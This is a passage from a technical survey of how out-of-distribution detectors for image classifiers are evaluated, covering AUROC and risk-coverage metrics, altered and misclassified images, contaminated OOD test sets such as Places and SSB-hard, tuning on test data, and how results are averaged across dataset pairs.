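| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | −1.03 |

Long and colleagues report that most detectors gain nearly 40 points of AUROC between the smallest and the largest semantic shift. This is consistent with the slopes for MSP, ASH and ODIN, which rise 5.3 to 5.6 points per step, or 37 to 39 points over seven steps. The slopes imply smaller gains for the Mahalanobis detector (about 25 points), GradNorm (9) and RankFeat (6). Long and colleagues suggest that RankFeat and GradNorm, which bases its score on the gradients of the network's last layer, may respond to low-level image features that CLIP doesn't capture.

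The covariate columns are relevant to the 2022 definition of far because they show whether covariate shift makes OOD images easier to detect, which would raise AUROC. On real images, for seven of the eight detectors, AUROC falls slightly as covariate shift increases. Long and colleagues think that moderate changes in appearance make the content harder for the network to recognise. ImageNet-21K has few drastic changes of style, so they generated images in 51 styles, including comic book, stained glass and papercut. On these images, AUROC rises with covariate shift for five of the eight detectors, perhaps because an extreme style is itself unfamiliar. The effect of covariate shift may therefore depend on its size, but the generated images also have distinctive patterns that a detector could pick up.

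The real images are also spread unevenly over the 64 subsets. The subset with the smallest shift of both kinds has 472,201 images. The one with the largest semantic and smallest covariate shift has 898, and the one with the smallest semantic and largest covariate shift has none. Long and colleagues leave out the subsets that are too small, so the averages for different semantic levels cover different ranges of covariate shift. The generated set doesn't have this problem because every subset contains 5,000 images.

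Long and colleagues consider a detector better if it has high semantic sensitivity and low covariate sensitivity. Favoring low covariate sensitivity is reasonable, but favoring high semantic sensitivity can mislead. A detector with an AUROC of 100% at every level of semantic shift would have a semantic sensitivity of zero, while one whose AUROC rose from 50% to 90% as the shift grew would have a high sensitivity. A steep slope shows that a detector responds to content, but also that it does much worse on classes close to its training classes than on more distant ones.

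## How should altered or misclassified images of known classes be scored?

AUROC and FPR95 both depend on a decision about which test images a detector should flag. If a classifier is trained to recognize dogs but not elephants, nearly everyone agrees that the detector should flag an elephant. Researchers disagree about whether the detector should flag a blurred image of a dog that the classifier still labels "dog", or a clear image of a dog that the classifier labels "cat".

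Suppose a test has eight images. Three clear dogs with the right label have OOD scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Two blurred dogs, also with the right label, have 0.30 and 0.40, two elephants have 0.25 and 0.60, and a clear dog with the label "cat" has 0.70. The scores stay the same in every row below, and only the rule changes:

| What the detector should flag | Blurred dogs, right label | Clear dog, wrong label | Elephants | AUROC |
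|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (standard test) | not in the test | pass | flag | 75% |
| New classes (full-spectrum test) | pass | pass | flag | 67% |
| Anything unlike the training images | flag | pass | flag | 75% |
| Anything the classifier gets wrong | pass | flag | flag | 87% |

### Adding altered images to the ID side

The standard benchmarks contain no blurred dogs, so they can't show whether a detector confuses a familiar object that looks odd with an unfamiliar one. Full-spectrum testing adds altered images of known classes to the ID side and leaves the OOD side unchanged. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues add three collections:

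- ImageNet-C contains photographs with artificial damage such as blur or noise. The benchmark uses 10,000 of them, drawn evenly from 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons.
- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, gathered by a procedure modelled on ImageNet's own.

With these additions, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near-OOD sets. MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy and uses it for both classification and detection, fell the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%. It went from three points behind MSP to five points ahead.

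The size of the drop depends on how many altered images the tester adds. AUROC against a mixed ID set is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by the number of images in each. The 45,000 ordinary images make up 47% of the mixed set, which also includes 30,000 images from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. MSP's average is 60.79%, so its AUROC against the altered images alone must be about 47%. This means MSP rates an altered image of a known class as more out-of-distribution than an image of a new class slightly more than half the time. The same calculation gives about 60% for MOS.

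Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for counting altered images as ID. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and a system that withholds its answer on every flagged image would discard correct answers. The second reason applies only when the classifier's answer is correct. The standard classifier labels 76% of the ordinary images correctly but only 54% of the mixed set, so it mislabels nearly half of the images that a detector is supposed to pass.

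### New classes that look like the old ones

A complementary test uses new classes whose images look similar to the ID images. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD for this from ImageNet-21K, which includes the thousand ID classes, so the ID and OOD images come from the same collection process. They removed the thousand classes and every broader or narrower category, since a category such as "frozen dessert" overlaps with the ID class "ice cream". They also removed everything under "organism", because the category tree classifies living things inconsistently and doesn't, for example, list "herbivore" as a parent of "cattle". The set therefore tests detection of new classes such as objects and foods, but not new animal or plant species. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six more checking for mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images of 637 classes.

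The table gives AUROCs for nine detectors, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. Max-Logit uses the highest logit without a softmax, Energy combines all the logits, and Max-Cosine is also based on the logits. ReAct clips the largest values in a late layer. The columns marked "ImageNet-R" use restyled images of the known classes instead of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The OOD images come from ImageNet-OOD in every column of results except the first.

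| Detector | New classes: OpenImage-O | New classes: ImageNet-OOD | New classes: ImageNet-OOD, with ImageNet-R | Failures: ImageNet-OOD | Failures: ImageNet-OOD, with ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 | 66.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 | 67.1 |
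| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 65.7 | 47.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 | 58.4 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 | 52.7 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Cosine has the largest gain over MSP, at 0.9 points, and ASH scores slightly below MSP. Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer detectors had benefited from covariate shift in the older test sets. However, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also contain different classes, so comparing these two columns can't show whether covariate shift explains the smaller gains.

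The ImageNet-R results are more direct evidence. All nine detectors have an AUROC below 50%, which means that they tend to give restyled images of known classes higher OOD scores than ordinary photographs of unknown ones. MSP is the least affected. The same happens with sketches, where AUROC ranges from 46.4% for MSP down to 26.3% for KNN. To check whether the restyled images were simply further from the training data, Yang and colleagues used a separate network, trained without labels, to measure each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet image. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct still separated the restyled images from ImageNet better than they separated the new classes from it.

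A small alteration can make an image rank as much more out-of-distribution under some detection scores, even when the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier kept the right label with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, every score they checked ranked the photograph as more in-distribution than over 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the zoom, that figure was 95% for MSP but only 62% for ViM.

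They also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. A network that hasn't been trained on any data has no in-distribution images, so AUROC should be about 50%. AUROC was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but blurred images got higher scores than ordinary ones and noisy images got lower scores. Some of the response to altered images must therefore come from the images' low-level patterns and not from anything the network has learned.

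The slight fall in AUROC that Long and colleagues found as covariate shift increased doesn't contradict this, because their photographs had few drastic style changes, and the researchers varied the look of the OOD images, not the ID ones.

### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

Failure detection means flagging every image that the classifier gets wrong, which always includes images from new classes. With ImageNet-R, MSP's AUROC is 48.0% for detecting new classes and 76.1% for detecting failures, although the images and scores are identical.

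Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that most researchers in the field say they want detectors to catch the classifier's errors. Papers on OOD detection commonly open with the danger of silent errors in medicine or driving, but their experiments test whether a detector can recognise images from another dataset. These tests leave out errors on altered images, and they count it as a false alarm when a detector flags a clear image of a dog that the classifier has mislabelled.

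Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) add in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that there is no clear point at which an altered image stops being in-distribution (ID). In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy is 93.7% at the lowest brightness setting and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at the next three. Any cut-off between ID and OOD along that scale is arbitrary, but the test labels show exactly which images the classifier got wrong.

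They also considered a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and no ID image, and so misses all of the classifier's errors on ID images. In at least half of their 18 tests with new classes, it would have missed more than 7% of all failures, meaning misclassified ID images and OOD images together. This share depends on the classifier's accuracy and the sizes of the test sets, and it can be far larger. The ImageNet classifier in OpenOOD v1.5 misclassifies about 10,700 of 45,000 ID images. A perfect OOD detector would therefore miss 65% of all failures when the OOD data is the small NINCO set, and 18% when it is the much larger SSB-hard.

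According to Yang and colleagues, several groups that adopted the failure criterion, including Averly and Chao (2023) in *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that newer detectors do not improve on MSP. MSP also leads both failure columns in Yang and colleagues' own table. Max-Logit is 0.7 points ahead of MSP on new classes and 2.8 points behind on failures, yet the two rank the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. The difference comes from the ImageNet images that the classifier gets wrong. Max-Logit scores these as less suspicious than MSP does, which helps it on the new-class task, where they should pass, but hurts it on the failure task, where they should be flagged.

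The main reply is that finding new classes can be a goal in itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps learning after deployment. To add "elephant" to its classes, it needs to collect elephants, and mislabelled dogs would hinder it. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and so no classifier errors to count. For tests of new classes, they propose a compromise: leave out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so that a detector's score doesn't depend on whether it flags them. In the eight-image example, this raises the standard AUROC from 75% to 100%.

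### Risk, coverage and the areas under their curves

When AUROC is used to score how well a detector flags the classifier's errors, those errors determine which images should be flagged. Some methods change how the classifier is trained, which also changes the set of images they are supposed to flag. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which also reflects the classifier's accuracy.

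To draw the curve, the tester accepts images one at a time, from the lowest OOD score to the highest. Coverage is the share of all images accepted so far. Selective risk is the share of the accepted images that have a wrong label. The eight images give:

| Images accepted | Coverage | Wrong labels so far | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
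| 5 | 62.5% | 1 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 75% | 1 | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 2 | 28.6% | 25% |
| 8 | 100% | 3 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

AURC is the average of the selective risks after each image, including the zeros for the first three. Here it is 16%, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected risk if the operator picks the coverage at random.

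*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very low OOD scores. These errors are counted early, when the error rate is calculated over few images. In a test with 1,000 images, an error on the image with the lowest score adds almost 11 times as much to AURC as an error on the image with the 500th-lowest score.

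Their alternative, AUGRC, replaces selective risk with generalized risk, the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all images. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in 500th place. With a for the classifier's accuracy on the whole test and AUROC_f for the AUROC with failures as the positives:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

The first term penalizes ranking failures and correct answers in the wrong order, and the second remains even if the ranking is perfect. In the example, a is 5/8 and AUROC_f is 87%, so AUGRC is 3.1% + 7.0%, or about 10%. AUGRC is the rate of undetected failures, averaged over all levels of coverage.

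AURC can improve when the ranking gets worse. Suppose detectors A and B each rank 20 images from most to least confident, and two of the images are misclassified. A ranks these two 1st and 20th, and B ranks them 8th and 12th. A has a better AUROC_f (50% against 47%) and a better AUGRC (5.0% against 5.3%), but a worse AURC (18% against 8%).

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared Deep Gamblers, which trains the network to abstain on doubtful images, with a score based on repeated runs with parts of the network switched off. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but its AURC was worse because of a handful of its 446 errors. Those images were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset, so AURC can magnify labeling mistakes. In a comparison of 13 scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

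Selective risk is one minus the precision of the accepted images, so AURC gives more weight to errors at the start of the ranking, much as AUPR does. This weighting can be useful to an operator who will act only on the safest tenth of images, although selective risk at 10% coverage would measure errors in that tenth more directly.

AURC and AUGRC values can't be compared between tests with different shares of failures. Even a perfect detector has an AURC of 15% and an AUGRC of 12.5% when half of the images are failures, but about 0.5% on both metrics when a tenth are.

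Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from four research fields on ordinary, altered and new-class images. MSP, or a version of it averaged over several runs, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. On CIFAR-10's own test images, AURC was 0.56% for MSP and 0.64% for Max-Logit. With TinyImageNet images as new classes, Max-Logit did better, at 19.1% compared with 19.8% for MSP. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who used both AURC and AUGRC, also found that simple probability scores did best at detecting misclassified images, while other scores became more competitive as the shift grew.

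Low numerical precision can make MSP look worse than it is. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that using 32-bit numbers caused rounding errors in 82% of cases, making the top probability exactly 1. The resulting ties lowered AUROC_f from 94.9% to 85.9%. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers, or dividing the logits by a temperature first, largely avoids this.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

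Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason why MSP is better suited to detecting failures than new classes. MSP measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose, not whether the image belongs to any known class. A classifier can have low confidence on an ordinary photograph that shows objects from two known classes, and high confidence in a wrong label for an object from a class it wasn't trained on. Detectors based on features have a related weakness, because training doesn't encourage a network to learn features that don't help distinguish its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

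Both kinds of mismatch appear at a larger scale. When Li and colleagues limited the ID data to ImageNet photographs with several correct labels, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Across 14 ImageNet models, logit-based detectors missed more than 60% of OOD images on average at a 5% false-alarm rate.

So a new-class AUROC depends partly on how many ambiguous photographs the ID set contains. Testers could show this by reporting results for clear and ambiguous images separately. They could also report an estimate of how well any detector could do with the same features. Li and colleagues estimated this by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, which no real detector could do. Even for the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below 100%. A non-linear classifier might reduce this shortfall, so it is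 better read as an estimate than as a limit, although they call it irreducible.

Their results also support reporting the classifier's accuracy on altered images next to any detection score. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of extra images, improved the detection of most new classes in their CIFAR-10 experiments but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten points. A standard new-class test would show only the improvement. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications, such as use across hospitals with different scanners, people would rather have a model that classifies altered images correctly than one that flags them.

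A tester who doesn't want to choose between the rules can report the share of images flagged in each group at a single threshold and let readers decide which flags are errors. In the eight-image example, a threshold of 0.35 flags none of the correctly labelled clear dogs, one of the two blurred dogs, one of the two elephants, and the dog labelled "cat".

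## Which faults in the test sets distort the numbers?

So far we have assumed that the images in an OOD test set show none of the training classes, and that the detector's developers didn't use that test set to build it. In several widely used tests, one of these assumptions is false. The resulting error can be larger than the differences between competing detectors' scores.

### Known objects in OOD images

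*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the OOD test sets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet, looking for objects from ImageNet's thousand classes and leaving out unclear cases. Such objects appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a selection of 50 kinds of scene that its makers believed to be absent from ImageNet. The share was 41.6% in SSB-hard but only 2.5% in a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist.

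Some of these images belong to a class that overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places has "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has "hay". Others belong to a new class but happen to include a known object, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky, or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures. Comparing class names finds only some of these images. ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, has a "police dog" class that mostly shows German shepherds. German shepherd is an ImageNet class, but the ImageNet-21K category tree doesn't link the two.

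The counts depend on a strict rule that an image is ID if it contains any known object, even in the background. One example shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. An operator who wants to hear about every unfamiliar animal would call this image OOD, but Bitterwolf and colleagues count it as ID because "orange" is a correct label for something in it. A vision transformer predicted "orange" with high confidence, so MSP accepted the image and the test recorded a miss. ResNet-50, a weaker network, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a detection. The operator's objection doesn't apply to overlapping classes, where the main subject itself is known.

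### How contamination limits each metric

Suppose a share p of the OOD set is really ID and gets the same scores as other ID images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector accepts 95% of those images, and the test counts each one as a miss. If m is the miss rate on the truly OOD images, then:

measured miss rate = 0.95p + (1 − p)m

A perfect detector has m = 0, but on Places it would still show a miss rate of 56.5%.

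As in full-spectrum testing, AUROC for a mixed set is a weighted average over its parts. The contaminated part contributes 50%, because its images score like the ID images on the other side of the comparison. With A for the AUROC on the truly OOD images:

measured AUROC = 0.5p + (1 − p)A

This can't exceed 1 − p/2, which is 79.2% for SSB-hard.

Contamination distorts the OOD-positive version of FPR95 most. If more than 5% of the OOD test set is contaminated, even a perfect detector has to flag some of the contaminated images to reach 95%. It has to flag a fraction (p − 0.05)/p of them, where p is the contaminated fraction of the set, and the same threshold then flags the same fraction of the real ID images. The following table applies these formulas to a perfect detector.

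| OOD set for ImageNet | Images with ID objects | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | False alarm rate at 95% detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 91.6% | 70.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 80.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0% | 98.8% |

### Do contaminated images score like ID images?

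Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect directly by removing the contaminated images from their samples and calculating the miss rate at 5% false alarms again. These are the results for one vision transformer; Species is a set of photographs of living things, 57.0% of them contaminated:

| Sample | MSP, before | MSP, after | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
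| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Cleaning also widened the Mahalanobis detector's lead over MSP on Places from about one point to eight. Only about 150 Places images were left after cleaning, so each detector's miss rate on them has a standard error of around four points, but cleaning lowered the miss rates by much more than that.

The drops are nevertheless smaller than the formula predicts. MSP has a true miss rate of 39.9%, so its measured miss rate on the uncleaned Places sample should have been about 73%, but it was 59.5%. The numbers fit if MSP accepted about 73% of the contaminated images, and the Mahalanobis detector about 76%, instead of the assumed 95%. The network may well be unsure about a known object that is small or half hidden. If a is the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts, the formula becomes pa + (1 − p)m. When a detector gets better at recognising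 background objects, a rises and so does its measured miss rate.

SSB-hard provides a second check. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports an AUROC of 80.64% for GEN on SSB-hard with one vision transformer. This is above the limit of 79.2%, but the excess alone proves little because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the limit. With a sample of 400 images, the contaminated share is uncertain by about five percentage points, which makes the limit uncertain by about 2.4 points.

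However, the limit also assumes that GEN is perfect on the truly OOD images, which is unlikely. On NINCO, which has no contamination, GEN's AUROC with the same network is 88.84%. If it did equally well on the truly OOD part of SSB-hard, the total would be 72.7%. Reaching 80.64% would require the contaminated images to score higher than ordinary ImageNet images about 69% of the time. Some of the contaminated images therefore probably don't score like ID images, and the limits in the table are too strict for real detectors.

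### How NINCO avoids the problem

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a clean replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species, and the rest come from food, object and scene datasets or from the web.

They first chose candidate classes, using dictionary definitions and biological classifications to rule out any that might fit an ImageNet label. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though one of the terms in that label refers only to the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion.

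Next, they inspected every image themselves. To help them remember a thousand classes, the screen showed a vision transformer's five best guesses for each image. They removed an image if it showed any part of a known object, if they couldn't tell whether it did, or if the animal or object it was supposed to show was missing.

Even clean images can be hard for a detector. The Mahalanobis detector with a vision transformer missed 98% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals, which look much like ImageNet's sea lions. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of the same photographs "fur seal", so they contain enough information to tell the two animals apart. But NINCO's 64 classes were selected to be varied and difficult, so a result on NINCO doesn't estimate how often a detector would miss a randomly chosen new class.

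OpenOOD v1.5 cleans its test sets unevenly. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the CIFAR classes. For ImageNet, they use all 49,000 SSB-hard images in the near-OOD group, alongside NINCO. Because they grouped the ImageNet test sets by difficulty, overlap with the ImageNet classes may partly explain why SSB-hard counts as near-OOD.

### Tuning on the data that is later scored

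Many detectors have adjustable settings, which some papers chose on the test data, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their examples include the papers that introduced ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector. ODIN's settings are a temperature and how much to change the pixels. The original Mahalanobis detector combines several layers of the network using weights fitted to ID and OOD images.

A common precaution is to tune on one half of an OOD dataset and score on the other half. This keeps the detector from scoring well by memorising individual images, but it can still learn features peculiar to the dataset. A detector tuned on half of SVHN could learn to recognise house numbers and do very well on the other half, without getting any better at detecting other kinds of OOD images.

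Lee and Kang measured how much of a reported gain disappears when the whole dataset is new to the detector. They split the ID test images and every OOD dataset into halves, one for fitting and one for scoring. For each OOD dataset t, they fitted the detector in two ways and scored it on the same images both times:

- w(t) is the AUROC when the OOD images used for fitting come from t itself.
- h(t) is the AUROC when they come from all the other OOD datasets in the benchmark.

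The inflation is the average of w(t) − h(t) over the datasets. The table gives average AUROCs for 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100. The "reported" figure comes from the usual procedure, and the "held out" figure is the average of h(t).

| What the tester fits | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
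| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation set | 89.40% | 89.41% | 80.74% | 80.73% |
| One constant, chosen on the dataset that is scored | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| A weighted sum of 13 scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| A linear function of all the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

The score in the first row combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes, and it needs no tuning. The linear function appears to beat this score by almost ten points on ImageNet, but its lead falls to 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent lead of nearly 14 points becomes a deficit of six.

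The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. At 5% false alarms, the linear function misses 5.0% of OOD images on ImageNet by the usual procedure and 35.3% when the dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, its miss rate rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, higher than the 72.7% miss rate for the score that needs no fitting.

The contamination of SSB-hard supports this explanation. To average 98.91% over five OOD sets, the linear function must reach an AUROC of at least 94.5% on SSB-hard, far above the limit of 79.2%. Even if it were perfect on the truly OOD images, it would have to rank the contaminated images above ordinary ImageNet images at least 87% of the time. The contaminated images show known objects by the strict rule, so the function is largely detecting that they come from SSB-hard.

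### Why some fits inflate more than others

The number of fitted parameters explains little of the inflation. When Lee and Kang replaced the weighted sum of 13 scores with larger and larger neural networks, with up to 540,000 parameters, inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points. Inflation depends more on whether the input contains information about which known classes an image resembles.

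They showed this using each image's distances to all the classes. When the distances are in their original order, a linear fit can learn that one OOD dataset tends to lie near certain classes. Sorting the distances by size keeps the same numbers but hides which class each belongs to. Sorting reduced inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

A little geometry explains the loss. Let Δ_t be the arrow from the centre of the ID features to the centre of OOD dataset t, measured in units that account for the spread of the features. The best linear fit on t points along this arrow and separates the two average scores by ‖Δ_t‖ standard deviations, where ‖Δ_t‖ is the arrow's length. A fit on the other datasets points in their average direction, at an angle θ_t to the arrow, and achieves only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. So:

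loss of separation = ‖Δ_t‖ × (1 − cos θ_t)

Lee and Kang report an average length of 3.55 for the full set of features and a cosine of about 0.49. With these values, the earlier formula for normally distributed scores with equal spread predicts an AUROC of 99.4% on the same dataset and 89.1% on a new one, close to the measured 98.9% and 91.7%. The predicted and measured losses have a rank correlation of 0.97 over all their fits on ImageNet.

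### Is any tuning safe?

Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set does not inflate results on average, and the difference was at most 0.28 points for any ImageNet network. The constant also improves results little, by about a quarter of a point on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues introduced separate validation data in version 1.5 so that nobody would need to tune on test images, but some validation and test images still come from the same datasets. The validation images are part of OpenImage-O for ImageNet and 20 classes of TinyImageNet for CIFAR, and the rest of each dataset is used for testing. A detector with more than one constant to tune could learn to recognise these two sources.

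The first version of OpenOOD leaked test classes into training more directly. Some detectors train on extra OOD images, and the classes in those images overlapped with the OOD test classes. Zhang and colleagues say this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) proposed OD-test, a procedure first circulated in 2018 that holds out a whole OOD dataset for testing. The tester chooses the detector's threshold and other settings on the ID dataset and one OOD dataset, then measures accuracy on the ID dataset and a different OOD dataset, giving ID and OOD data equal weight. The researchers ran each method on 308 combinations of three datasets and found the usual two-dataset tests too optimistic by comparison.

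OD-test is stricter than Lee and Kang's comparison in that it measures accuracy, which falls if the threshold doesn't carry over to the new dataset. AUROC wouldn't show this. OD-test also allows tuning on only one OOD dataset. With the unsorted distances on ImageNet, Lee and Kang found that inflation was 13.7 points after fitting on one other dataset and 8.3 after fitting on four. It was still falling at four, so a larger collection might reduce it further.

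### A trained class relabelled as OOD

An easy way to create a hard test is to pick one class from a dataset and call it OOD. The tester must then remove that class from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test with scanned documents that omitted this step. The class "Memo" served as OOD, although the model had learned it and the detector's reference data included Memo documents from the training set.

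The detector, which measures how a document's representation changes when parts of the network are switched off, had an AUROC of 32.6%. In the contamination formula, p is 1 here, so an AUROC near 50% would be expected. The lower value means that a memo looked more typical than another known document in about two out of three comparisons. After Balachandran deleted the memo class and retrained the model, the same detector had an AUROC of 91.1% on memos. Replacing memos with advertisements, which the original model had never seen, gave 93.6%.

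An AUROC well below 50% is a warning sign, but a leak doesn't always push it that low. In the same test, the Mahalanobis detector had 55.5% and KNN 63.4%, which a reader could mistake for weak detection of a difficult class. Balachandran therefore proposes comparing the detectors with a simple classifier that is given the ID and OOD labels. If that classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly while no ordinary detector reaches 65%, a leak is likely. In a trial on CIFAR data, this rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

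The rule flagged only one of 24 standard combinations of datasets and networks, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. Balachandran attributes that to the difficulty of the pair, not to a leak. The fault is therefore mainly a risk for people who build their own tests by splitting a dataset. They can check a suspicious result by removing the class from the detector's reference data and rerunning the detector, without retraining the network. If AUROC rises sharply, the reference data was the cause.

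### Traces of resizing

Image processing can make a test too easy. To use larger photographs as OOD data for a CIFAR classifier, a tester has to crop or shrink them. Shrinking an image by keeping every second pixel, without averaging the neighbours first, leaves jagged edges and speckles. If the ID images don't have these marks, a detector can separate the two datasets by the marks alone, and its AUROC is then weak evidence of how well it detects new classes. The untrained networks in the previous section show that such low-level patterns alone can change a score.

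The tester can check whether resizing affects AUROC by shrinking the same OOD photographs with two methods. The classes and composition stay the same, so a large change in AUROC must come from the resizing method. Papers should name the method as well as the final size, because two sets of 32-pixel images made from the same photographs can differ greatly in difficulty.

Easy test sets are still useful when they are labelled as easy. Bitterwolf and colleagues supply 17 sets of simple artificial images with NINCO, including plain colours, stripes and noise. They suggest that a detector fails a set if it misses more than 10% of the images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With one vision transformer, ViM had the third-lowest average miss rate of 11 detectors on NINCO, but it classified every plain white image as ID.

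## How are results averaged over dataset pairs?

A detector tested on six OOD datasets has six AUROCs and six FPR95s, and each additional ID dataset adds more. Papers therefore average these results, usually putting the averages in the abstract and main table and the results for individual pairs in an appendix or online sheet. The choice of average can change which detector ranks first, and some averages don't correspond to any threshold an operator could set.

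### From dataset pairs to one number

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues calculate each metric separately for every dataset pair, then take the unweighted mean over the near-OOD sets and over the far-OOD sets. They report the mean and standard deviation of these averages over three training runs, except on ImageNet-1K, where most detectors use a single pretrained network. Some papers also report an overall mean.

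Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, print all the figures needed to follow these steps. Their own detector trains a network to rank the classes in a typical order for each predicted class, and flags inputs that break the order. They compare it with more than 30 others, including MSP, which has these FPR95 values with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset:

| OOD set | Group | FPR95 | Standard deviation over runs |
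|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 53.08% | 4.86 |
| TinyImageNet | near | 43.27% | 3.00 |
| MNIST | far | 23.64% | 5.81 |
| SVHN | far | 25.82% | 1.64 |
| Textures | far | 34.96% | 4.64 |
| Places365 | far | 42.47% | 3.81 |

MSP's mean FPR95 is 48.17% on the near-OOD datasets and 31.72% on the far-OOD datasets. The paper defines FPR95 with ID as the positive class, but its AUROCs match to the last digit those that Zhang and colleagues report for OpenOOD v1.5, which treats OOD as positive. The MSP percentages are therefore most likely the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD inputs are detected.

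There are two obvious ways to get an overall figure. The mean of the six sets is 37.2%, and the mean of the two group means is 39.9%. The first gives every set a weight of one sixth, so the near sets together count for a third. The second gives each near set a quarter and each far set an eighth. If N is the near mean and F the far mean, then:

mean of six sets = (2N + 4F) / 6

mean of two groups = (N + F) / 2

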